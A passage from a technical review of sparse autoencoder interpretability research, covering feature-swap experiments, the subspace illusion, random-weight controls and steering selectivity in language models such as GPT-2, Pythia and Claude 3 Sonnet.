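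The encouraging results come from a narrow setting. The SAEs were trained only on IOI sentences, which follow templates, and the limit of three active features matches the number of attributes the researchers were looking for.

### Swapping facts about cities

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public SAEs that had not been trained for any particular task. They used the RAVEL benchmark's questions about which country and continent a city is in. After removing cities that GPT-2 Small didn't know and those with names longer than one token, they had 40 cities, which gave 1,600 base-source pairs for each attribute.

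For each SAE, they learned a mask that selects the features to swap. One mask had to change the country and preserve the continent, and another had to do the reverse. They trained the masks on 70% of the pairs and tested them on 20%, keeping the rest for validation. Single neurons, selected in the same way, served as a baseline. DAS, which can learn new directions for exactly this task, showed what was achievable. These are the percentages of correct answers at layer 1 when the aim was to change only the country:

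| Features swapped | Country changed correctly | Continent preserved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI SAE (Top-k) | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Bloom SAE (standard) | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the output | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve later layers too | 86 | 33 | 59 |

At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE averaged 70, compared with 73 for neurons and 94 for DAS. The other three SAEs scored lower than the neurons at both layers.

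The DAS result shows that GPT-2 Small holds the two facts in separate directions. The high-level model with two variables is therefore reasonable, and the failures are evidence against the SAE features rather than against that model.

Even an average score of about 70 may reflect little separation between country and continent. The mask for changing the country swapped 89% of the neurons, while the mask for changing the continent swapped 12%. Swapping every neuron would always import the new country, and would preserve the continent whenever the two cities shared one. In the other test, swapping nothing would always preserve the country, and would give the right continent whenever the cities shared one. The neurons scored 96 and 46 on the first test and 97 and 48 on the second, which is about what these two strategies would produce if nearly half of the pairs shared a continent. The OpenAI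 SAE's scores have the same pattern.

Reconstruction error explains only part of the gap. The model answered 95% of the questions correctly when it ran on the OpenAI SAE's layer 1 reconstruction without any swap, but changing the country with that SAE's features failed to preserve the continent about half the time. Together with the IOI results, this suggests that SAEs trained on general text often don't provide features that can be swapped cleanly, even where clean directions exist. Both studies used GPT-2 Small, so they are weak evidence about larger models and newer dictionaries.

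### Swaps that work through dormant pathways

A swap can also produce the predicted output without showing anything about how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens when someone swaps only one direction of an activation. Geiger is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from within the causal abstraction programme.

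Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on both inputs, but changing it would affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Replacing either coordinate's value on B with its value on A has no downstream effect.

Now swap along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of A and B onto it are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to B's activation:

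$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The dormant coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The diagonal appears to carry the information that distinguishes A from B and to control the output, but those two properties come from unrelated directions. Swapping the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and swapped the activations' components along it between prompts that differ only in the order of the names. They measured the percentage by which the swap reduced the average gap between the correct name's logit and the other name's. At 0% the swap has no effect on the gap, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

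| Part swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing a component that cannot influence the output by itself eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects, so the model does appear to use the direction there. The illusion also occurred in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. For the IOI task, an effective direction could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

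They expect the problem to be common in MLPs that play no part in a task but sit between two components that do. Such an MLP still receives the information passing through the residual stream. Its hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so many directions in that layer have no effect on the MLP's output. They recommend searching for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which all the information must pass, and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the model's output.

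An SAE's decoder directions are less prone to this problem than directions found by DAS, because SAE training doesn't select directions for their effect on the output. But the training doesn't rule out a decoder direction with both a disconnected part and a dormant part, particularly in an SAE trained on an MLP's hidden layer. Removing the disconnected part and repeating the swap tests for this directly.

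### Alignments that can fit any network

DAS learns a rotation, which is a linear map. Geiger and colleagues did not want to restrict the theory to linear maps. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis may be too narrow, and that non-linear translations may be necessary to find some modular features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if non-linear maps are allowed, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

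The main assumptions are that every input produces different activations at each layer of the network, and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. An arbitrary invertible map can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation and arrange the new coordinates so that every swap yields an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The alignment then succeeds because of the map, so it isn't evidence of how the network solves the task.

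The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues aligned language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with a simple algorithm for the IOI task, using a reversible neural network as the map. IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage. With linear maps, IIA rose as the model's performance improved. On the hierarchical equality task, non-linear maps also exceeded 80% IIA on untrained networks.

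One response is to require linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, but the lack of known non-linear cases may partly be because researchers have mostly looked for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues also found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn some of the solution themselves.

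Another response is to test the alignment on inputs it was not fitted to. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on such inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map had low IIA. They accept that generalisation should play a crucial role, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and they advise researchers to judge case by case.

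Overfitting is less of a danger for SAE features, because the encoder and decoder are trained without reference to any high-level model, and only the selection of features is fitted to the hypothesis. Some overfitting is still possible, since a mask can choose among thousands of features. Chaudhary and Geiger trained each mask on 1,120 swaps and tested it on other swaps between the same 40 cities. Reusing the cities favours the SAEs, so it cannot explain their poor results, but a high score would have needed confirmation on cities that were not used to train the mask.

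## Whether claims about sparse autoencoders assume a single use

The claim that SAEs find monosemantic features rests largely on two papers from 2023 and a larger study from 2024. In all three, the researchers examined what some features do as well as when they are active, but most of their evidence about typical features concerns only activation. Inferring from this evidence that features have a single use also requires an assumption about how trained models work.

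### Three conditions for a useful dictionary

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a dictionary to be useful for understanding a network. People must be able to describe when each feature is active, and the description must hold on varied texts, including artificial ones written to test it. They must also be able to describe how changing the feature affects later layers, and this description must be consistent with the first. Finally, the features together must explain a significant part of what the layer does.

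The condition about later layers comes close to functional monosemanticity, but it requires only that a feature's effects make sense, not that the feature have a single use. Bricken and colleagues included it because an SAE is trained only on activations, so its features "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone". SAE training doesn't use the features' effects on the output, so sensible effects would have to come from the model. The researchers took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient post-hoc description.

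### The Arabic script feature

The most detailed test in "Towards Monosemanticity" concerned a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its value is above 5. The feature misses some Arabic text, including several examples of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active instead.

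Bricken and colleagues measured the feature's effects in three ways. They first multiplied its decoder direction by the weights that come after it to find how much it raises or lowers each token's logit. Most values were near zero, and a small separate group of much higher values belonged mainly to Arabic characters and fragments of them. These numbers could exaggerate the feature's importance, for example if it were active only where other features make Arabic tokens extremely unlikely. So they also ablated the feature throughout a text. The model then predicted Arabic characters less well and improved only on punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. Finally, they held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and it produced text that fitted the feature's interpretation.

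This is good evidence that the feature encodes Arabic script and that the model uses it to predict Arabic script. The ablation also provides some evidence against other uses, because Bricken and colleagues measured its effect on every token in the text, not only the Arabic ones. But the feature is seldom active outside Arabic text, so ablating it was unlikely to reveal a second use elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues also say they chose the features they studied in detail, including this one, because those features were easy to analyse.

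### Evidence for the whole dictionary

To test whether typical features are also interpretable, Bricken and colleagues had one team member score features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scorer rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, partly on whether the same explanation fitted both the activating texts and the promoted tokens. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

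They also tested the features' effects automatically. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it. A language model then used only this explanation to judge whether a token was one of those the feature promotes most or a random one. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

An accuracy of 74% is well above chance, but a judge could reach it even if features had two unrelated uses. Suppose that half of a feature's promoted tokens fit its explanation and the other half belong to an unrelated concept. A judge that accepts only the tokens that fit will be right about all the random tokens and half of the promoted ones. Since the test contains equal numbers of each, the judge's accuracy will be 75%. The result shows that explanations based on activation often correctly describe some of a feature's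 effects, but not that they describe all of them.

To test whether the features explain much of what the layer does, *Towards Monosemanticity* replaced the MLP's activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. This kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides. But any other dictionary with the same reconstructions would also score 79%, even if it built them from completely different features.

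### Why one layer makes the inference easier

The model in these experiments had a single layer, with the SAE trained on the hidden neurons of its MLP. After that point, there are only the MLP's output weights $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, the final normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$. With the approximation to normalisation that Bricken and colleagues used, ablating feature $i$ in context $c$ changes the logits by roughly

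$$\Delta_i(c) \approx -\frac{z_i}{s_c}\, W_U\, P\, W_{\mathrm{out}}\, d_i$$

Normalisation divides the vector by $s_c$, and $P$ is a fixed matrix for the rest of the normalisation. Only $z_i$ and $s_c$ depend on the text, and they affect only the strength of the change. No later attention module can carry the feature to another position, and no later MLP can combine it with other features.

In this model, every feature nearly meets the strictest definition of a single use, which is having the same output direction in every context, but even a random direction would. The only remaining question is whether the tokens that the direction promotes belong to one concept, and a list of those tokens describes nearly everything the feature does.

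In a deeper model, all the later layers take the place of the fixed matrix, and their response to the feature depends on the context. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the one-layer structure might make their results less likely to generalise. They also justified paying less attention to weak activations by assuming that stronger ones have larger effects. They could make a strong case for this assumption in a one-layer model, but wrote that there was no "watertight argument" for it in larger models.

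### Inputs and outputs in Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two multi-layer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They used "monosemantic" to describe which inputs activate a feature. Their ideal monosemantic feature is active only on text that corresponds to one real-world feature. They examined effects on the output separately, and described the features in their case studies as "not only monosemantic" but also predictable in their effects. In this usage, calling a feature monosemantic does not imply that it has only one use.

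One of their examples is a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes. Ablating it lowered the logit of "s" more than any other, which makes sense because "s" follows the apostrophe in words such as "let's". But it also lowered about 12,000 logits overall. For clarity, their chart shows only decreases of more than 0.1. The many small decreases may be interference, but a weak second use would also produce small decreases.

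The design of Cunningham and colleagues' SAE assumes part of the link between encoding and use. Each feature had the same encoder and decoder vector, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the one that defines it, or very similar. In the miniature SAE from the first section, this restriction would give the France feature false positives on past-tense texts.

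"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" evaluates typical features using automated explanations of when they activate. SAE features scored much higher than the alternatives in early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The paper suggests that late features may be more complex and are often best explained by their effects on the output, which the explaining model could not see. A feature could also score well without representing a single concept. Of the first five features in one dictionary, the highest-scoring one was described as active on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns.

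"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" reports a causal test of groups of features on the indirect object identification task. The test copied feature values from a sentence with one name into a sentence with another, and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for the first sentence. Reaching a given match took fewer SAE features than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). An algorithm chose the features for this task, so the result shows that a small group of features can control the answer, but not what else those features do.

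### Specificity and steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues tried to show, for each of four features, that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active (specificity) and that changing the feature has a relevant effect on the model's behaviour.

In the grading by Claude 3 Opus described earlier, all the texts that strongly activated the features fitted the proposed concepts well. To test the features' effect on behaviour, Templeton and colleagues clamped them to extreme values. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They had interpreted the feature using only texts in which it was active, but they steered the model on texts in which it was not, so the result was a real test of the interpretation. They called such results compelling evidence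 that their interpretations match how the model uses the features.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" separates encoding from use especially carefully in its study of a feature for errors in computer code. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, and on other mistakes such as division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose. The paper notes that this showed only that the feature responds to bugs, and that testing whether it also controls behaviour would take different experiments. When the researchers clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the code would have produced without it.

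Another feature was active on functions that perform addition, including functions that add only by calling another function. Clamping it to five times its maximum activation made the model output 3 as the return value of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

These experiments show that several features have effects predictable from what they encode. They are less informative about whether the features have other effects, because each example shows a prompt chosen to bring out the expected behaviour. The clamped values are also far outside the normal range.

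To assess typical features, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features were much easier to explain and more specific, but both measures used only activations. The comparison had no equivalent of the 2023 test of promoted tokens, even though a feature's use is harder to infer from its activations in a deeper model. They wrote that they lacked "rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

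The founding papers therefore don't simply assume that a feature that encodes one concept has one use. People make that assumption when they treat high activation scores for a whole dictionary as evidence that it lists the units in which the model computes.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the inference needs a second line that people rarely state:

1. The feature is active only when a certain concept is present.
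2. A trained model writes into its activations only what later layers use, and in the units in which they use it.
3. Therefore, later layers use the feature as that concept and as nothing else.

The premise is somewhat plausible. If networks store features in superposition, each added feature interferes with others, so training should tend to remove information that no later layer uses. Training also adjusts early and late layers together, which could lead them to use the same units.

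But training may put little pressure on the model to remove information along directions that no later layer reads, because that information does little harm. The residual stream also starts with each token's embedding, the vector that the model assigns to the token, and carries it forward until some layer cancels it. Some of what an SAE finds at layer 10 could therefore be left over from the input.

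Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would follow only if we also assumed that the SAE's features are the units the model writes. As the coloured shapes example showed, a sparse dictionary can contain a feature for "blue square" even when the model writes and uses colour and shape separately.

We can't tell from activations alone whether a feature has a single use, but we can test whether high activation scores depend on it having one. If SAEs score just as well on networks that have learned no uses for anything, the scores are not evidence of use.

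### SAEs trained on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports this test for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, with new noise each time a token appeared.

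A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and a judge used the descriptions to decide whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, while the control scored close to chance. Random weights preserved something about the text that was enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

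One way this can happen is that a random layer keeps sparse structure that already exists in its input. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_i z_i\, d_i$. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\, (W d_i)$$

The directions have changed, but the activation values $z_i$ are the same. If $z_i$ was above zero only for the word "France" before the layer, it still is afterwards, and an SAE may find it. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, but in small experiments the researchers found that random networks can preserve sparse structure through these too, and may even add to it.

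SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones, as the researchers say, even though the average scores don't show it. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, while features from random models tended to be active on only one or a few. Descriptions of single-token features are easy to write and check, so they can score as highly as descriptions of abstract ones.

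This also helps explain why Bricken and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar control, in which they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE learned many single-token features, and others whose activating texts they couldn't make sense of. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the data alone. In the Pythia experiments, too, small random models scored relatively poorly, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed with size. Earlier work on board games found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the input the way words are.

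A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the results are valid but partly due to the method used to generate and score explanations. A better method might distinguish trained models from random ones by rewarding abstract features. But it would still measure what features encode, and a random model could in principle encode a concept that no later layer has learned to use.

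### SAEs with frozen random weights

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a normally trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 and compared them with three restricted versions. One had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training, and another had random encoder vectors that stayed fixed. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

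The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the normal SAE on explanations of activation, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. More surprisingly, it also did well on the RAVEL test of whether an edit can change one fact about a city and preserve the others:

| | Normal | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RAVEL score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

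The first row is for one type of SAE with 160 active features, and the second is for another type at various levels of sparsity.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen results support this less than they seem to, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. If $r$ is the random start and $t$ is a useful direction perpendicular to it, the SAE can learn $0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with $t$. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can end up far closer to a useful one than a random direction typically would.

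The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and training makes a clear difference in that case. The RAVEL score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The normal SAE scored roughly 0.23 above that level, while the SAE with a frozen decoder scored only 0.07 to 0.12 above it.

Still, SAEs with random decoder directions had some success at editing, and they matched the normal SAE's score of 0.70 on one test of whether a single feature can identify a concept. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The editing test also selects a group of features to swap, so a dictionary can pass it even if no feature has a single use.

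Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well whether it recovers nearly all of the true features or hardly any. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

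### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Two SAEs trained on the same model often find different features, although they should find the same ones if the model's activations are made up of definite units and SAEs recover those units. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

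Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, pairing each feature with at most one counterpart. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2, only 2% of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well, and on several other benchmarks they scored close to the 500-million-token SAE or better. Dictionaries with mostly different features can receive similar scores, so we can't use the scores to determine which of them, if any, contains the model's own units.

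Two of those benchmarks ablate features. One measures whether ablating the features for one class affects mainly that class, and the other measures whether ablation can remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how noisy such measures are, whether they agree with known answers on artificial data, and whether they can tell better-trained SAEs from worse ones. The two ablation benchmarks failed several of the checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them. Similar scores on them are therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries work equally well.

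Features could be real even if the dictionary changes between runs. Ghosh and colleagues cite work showing that different SAEs span similar spaces even when their individual features differ. They also cite work in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and fell into groups that recurred between runs. Within such a group, the data may not determine which directions to choose. If activations fill a plane evenly, for example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ describe it no better than the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Or the model may have many more units than the SAE has features, and each run finds a different selection of them.

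Some features are clearly stable. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random start and found an Arabic script feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original. The DNA sequence feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.92. Such features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one SAE. But both models learned from the same data, so a pattern in the data could also explain the match. The features also promote similar tokens in both models, which is better evidence that the models use them, because the SAEs had no information about which tokens the features promote.

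### The strong feature hypothesis

The missing premise is part of a broader view that critics have named the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis is that everything a network represents, not just some things, corresponds to a direction in its activation space, and that each of these directions has one meaning that a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. If both parts were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and one could check the model's safety by going through the catalogue.

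Encoding one concept and having one downstream use are independent properties. A network could compute entirely with directions that have no human description. For example, a variable might count how many times a procedure has run. It would have a precise role inside the network but might not correspond to anything in the input or output, so a list of the texts that activate it would look meaningless. Such a feature would have one use without encoding any concept from a list of human-describable ones.

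A related objection is that a feature's meaning depends on its use, which depends on the circuit it belongs to. The examples that most strongly activate a feature might suggest something narrow, such as the names of professions, while the circuit that selects verb forms uses the feature only as a plural marker. The examples would then be a poor guide to the feature's role in that circuit.

Critics also doubt that a network needs a separate feature for everything it can be said to know. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched hundreds of continuations. Some variable will record the choice, but there may be no variable that represents the reason. Similarly, a model might pursue a goal through many separate habits, with no "goal" feature for a sparse autoencoder to find. A larger dictionary of features would not help, and in the extreme case it could have one feature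 for every text in the training data, which would explain nothing.

It is unclear how many researchers ever believed the full hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues did not commit to it, and researchers can train SAEs without accepting it. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions. That claim is enough for finding some interesting or worrying features, but not for guaranteeing that the list of features is complete.

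The hypothesis is also difficult to test, because failing to find a feature could mean either that the model doesn't represent the concept as a direction or that the SAE missed it. One kind of counterevidence would be a structure in the network that has a clear function but that one-dimensional features can't describe. But a defender could then widen the definition of a feature, and if that is always allowed, no result could count against the hypothesis.

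### Which applications need a single use

Many applications of sparse autoencoders don't assume that a feature has a single downstream use. Someone who uses features to sort a large collection of documents by topic needs them to be active on the right documents, but it doesn't matter whether the language model uses them. Even features from a transformer with random weights would work if they were accurate.

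Monitoring for a subject, such as discussion of weapons, does not require knowing how later layers use a feature, but monitoring for what the model is doing does. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A feature for deception might be active because the model is reading a novel about a swindler, so its activity alone does not show that the model is about to deceive someone.

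For steering, having one downstream use matters more than encoding one concept. A feature that activates in unrelated contexts can still be a good steering vector if its effect is confined to one concept, because steering adds the decoder direction regardless of the encoder's output. Tracing a circuit requires both properties, because in an explanation such as "the France feature raises *Paris*", the label describes both what activates the feature and what the next component receives.

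| Application | Must the feature encode one concept? | Must it have one use? |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis: finding or sorting texts | Yes. Missed texts matter as well as false positives. | No. |
| Monitoring for a subject | Yes, including on unusual texts. | No. |
| Monitoring for what the model is about to do | Yes. | Its use must at least include the behaviour in question. Other uses matter if they make it active when there is no danger. |
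| Steering | No, although its activations help people to find it. | Yes, at the strengths and in the contexts where someone will steer. |
| Circuit tracing | Yes, for the label to describe what activates it. | Yes. Every component in the circuit that reads it must treat it as the same variable. |
| Editing one fact or concept | Only if the edit relies on its activation to decide where to apply. | Yes, and the edit must also cover any other features that supply the same information. |

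## Experiments comparing what features respond to with what they change

Researchers usually choose features for steering or circuit tracing by looking at the texts that activate them. This works only if what a feature responds to predicts well what it changes. Several teams have measured both in the same model.

### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2024 tests on 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet gave early evidence that steering a feature can have effects outside the concept it is labelled with. The labels came from the texts that activate the features. Raising the steering factor of a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age bias. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected,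 but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

Steering within this range left the model's general knowledge roughly intact, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change in its immigration answers. But the change may be a consequence of the concept rather than a second use of the feature. The two views often occur together in political writing, and a model that has learned this would predict one from the other. In preliminary tests on the same two topics, changing the prompt was about as specific as steering, which fits this explanation. The team studied only 29 of millions of features, so the tests show that side effects occur but not how common they are.

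### Four labelled concepts

Mueller and colleagues designed a test that makes side effects easier to recognise. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The grammar can combine these values freely, so a sentence's domain can't be predicted from its tense. For some SAEs, the researchers made science and positive sentiment occur together in the training sentences, with correlations of up to 1.

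Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on about 382,000 of these sentences, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The disentanglement score, which is high when each feature helps to predict only one concept, was high for every kind of SAE and lower for the models' raw activations. Completeness was low, and a classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could. They therefore expected that steering a single feature might fail to change that feature's concept but would rarely change other concepts.

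To test this, the researchers found the feature whose activation correlated best with each concept value, such as "past" or "science", and steered the model by setting that feature to five times its maximum activation. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that it could not cause any of the changes. They then used linear probes on the model's last layer to score each of the eleven values in log-odds, and compared the scores with and without steering.

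### The selectivity score

Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the probe's score for value $j$ when someone steers the feature for value $i$. The feature's selectivity is

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \notin C(i)} |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where $C(i)$ contains all values of the feature's own concept. For the science feature, the sum leaves out news, fantasy and other, because these should fall when science rises. Here is an invented result for that feature:

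| Science | Active | Passive | Past | Present | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | +1 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +2 | −1 | −1 |

The seven side effects add up to 9, so the selectivity is $3/9 = 0.33$, even though each side effect is smaller than the change in science. The sum also counts some shifts twice, because when the probe's score moves from present to past, both values are added to the sum, while the target adds only one value to the numerator.

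The sum has seven terms for a domain, eight for a sentiment, and nine for a voice or tense. A completely unselective feature, which changed every score equally, would therefore have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14. A feature with a selectivity of 0.29 has side effects that add up to 3.4 times the change in its target, but the average side effect is only 38% to 49% as large as that change. Selectivity has no upper limit, because the sum would be zero for a perfectly selective feature.

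These are the average scores, with the best feature's score in brackets:

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

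A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences rather than from single activations. All three kinds of SAE had substantial side effects, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Even in the best average result, a Top-k score of 0.84, a typical side effect was 13% to 17% as large as the change in the target. Correlation in the training data had no consistent effect, lowering the Top-k score in Pythia but raising it in Gemma.

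The low scores for ReLU SAEs may not generalize to the SAEs people normally use, because these ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse. About 45% of features were active at a time in the one for Pythia and about half in the one for Gemma, compared with 2.4% and 0.6% in the Top-k SAEs. Sparsity isn't enough to ensure selectivity, though, since the sparse shift autoencoder for Pythia had about 1% of its features active and also averaged 0.29 at low correlation.

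Arad and colleagues had found that features that detect a concept rarely control it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with the features that had the largest estimated effect on each probe's score. The changes became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly. Choosing features for their strong effect on one concept does not prevent them from affecting others.

The experiment compares encoding and use only indirectly, because the disentanglement score describes a whole dictionary, whereas the steering results describe the few features that correlate best with the labels. The score also tends to be high when there are thousands of features and only a handful of concepts. The experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee selective steering. To find out whether encoding and use are related, researchers would have to compare them feature by feature.

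### Why additive effects are not selective effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered features in pairs, to see whether one feature changes the effect of another. If it does not, the effects should add up:

$$\Delta_{\{i,k\},\,i} = \Delta_{ii} + \Delta_{ki}$$

The left side is the change in the score for value $i$ from steering both features at once. The right side adds the changes from steering each feature in a separate run. The researchers tried steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation and compared the predicted changes with the real ones. For science and for positive sentiment, $R^2$, the share of variation that the prediction explains, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in both models.

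Additive effects don't make the features selective, because each feature can affect any number of concepts without altering the other's effects. Suppose that feature A raises concept A by 3 and concept B by 2, while feature B raises concept A by 2 and concept B by 3. Steering both features raises each concept by 5, as the formula predicts, but each feature still affects both concepts.

If the effects are additive and also proportional to steering strength, two features with side effects could together produce a selective edit. For example, steering A at a strength of 3 and B at −2 would raise concept A by $9 - 4 = 5$ and leave concept B unchanged, since $6 - 6 = 0$. This requires measuring the side effects first, because they can't be inferred from the texts that activate the features.

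The high $R^2$ may partly reflect strong steering, which produces the largest changes and can dominate the calculation, hiding interactions at ordinary strengths. For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity is nearly guaranteed because they edit the last layer and the probes that read this layer are linear.

### Steering beyond the normal range

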